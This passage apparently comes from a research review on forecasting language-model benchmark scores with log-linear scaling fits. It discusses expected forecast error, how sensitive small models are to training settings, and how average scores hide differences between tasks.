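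A log-linear fit therefore justifies forecasting the average score of a model a few times larger, from the same family and with the same recipe and mix of tasks. Krajewski and colleagues' results suggest that an error of a few points would be normal. Wang and colleagues held whole categories of tasks out of instruction tuning, but none of the four forecasting studies above did, so the error on such tasks could be larger.

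The training recipe matters because small models are more sensitive to it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models with randomly chosen training settings. Only 7.9 percent of the settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent for a 134-million-parameter model. They found no scaling law with four settings per size and needed 256 to estimate one accurately. If instruction tuning behaves the same way, the Tk-Instruct slope may be too steep, since four of the five models shared one recipe.

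The average also hides differences between tasks. On a test of 119 tasks, a 12-point rise could mean that every task improved by 12 points, or that 14 tasks went from 0 to 100 while the other 105 did not change. The fitted slope is the same in both cases, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict whether a larger model will succeed at a particular unseen task.
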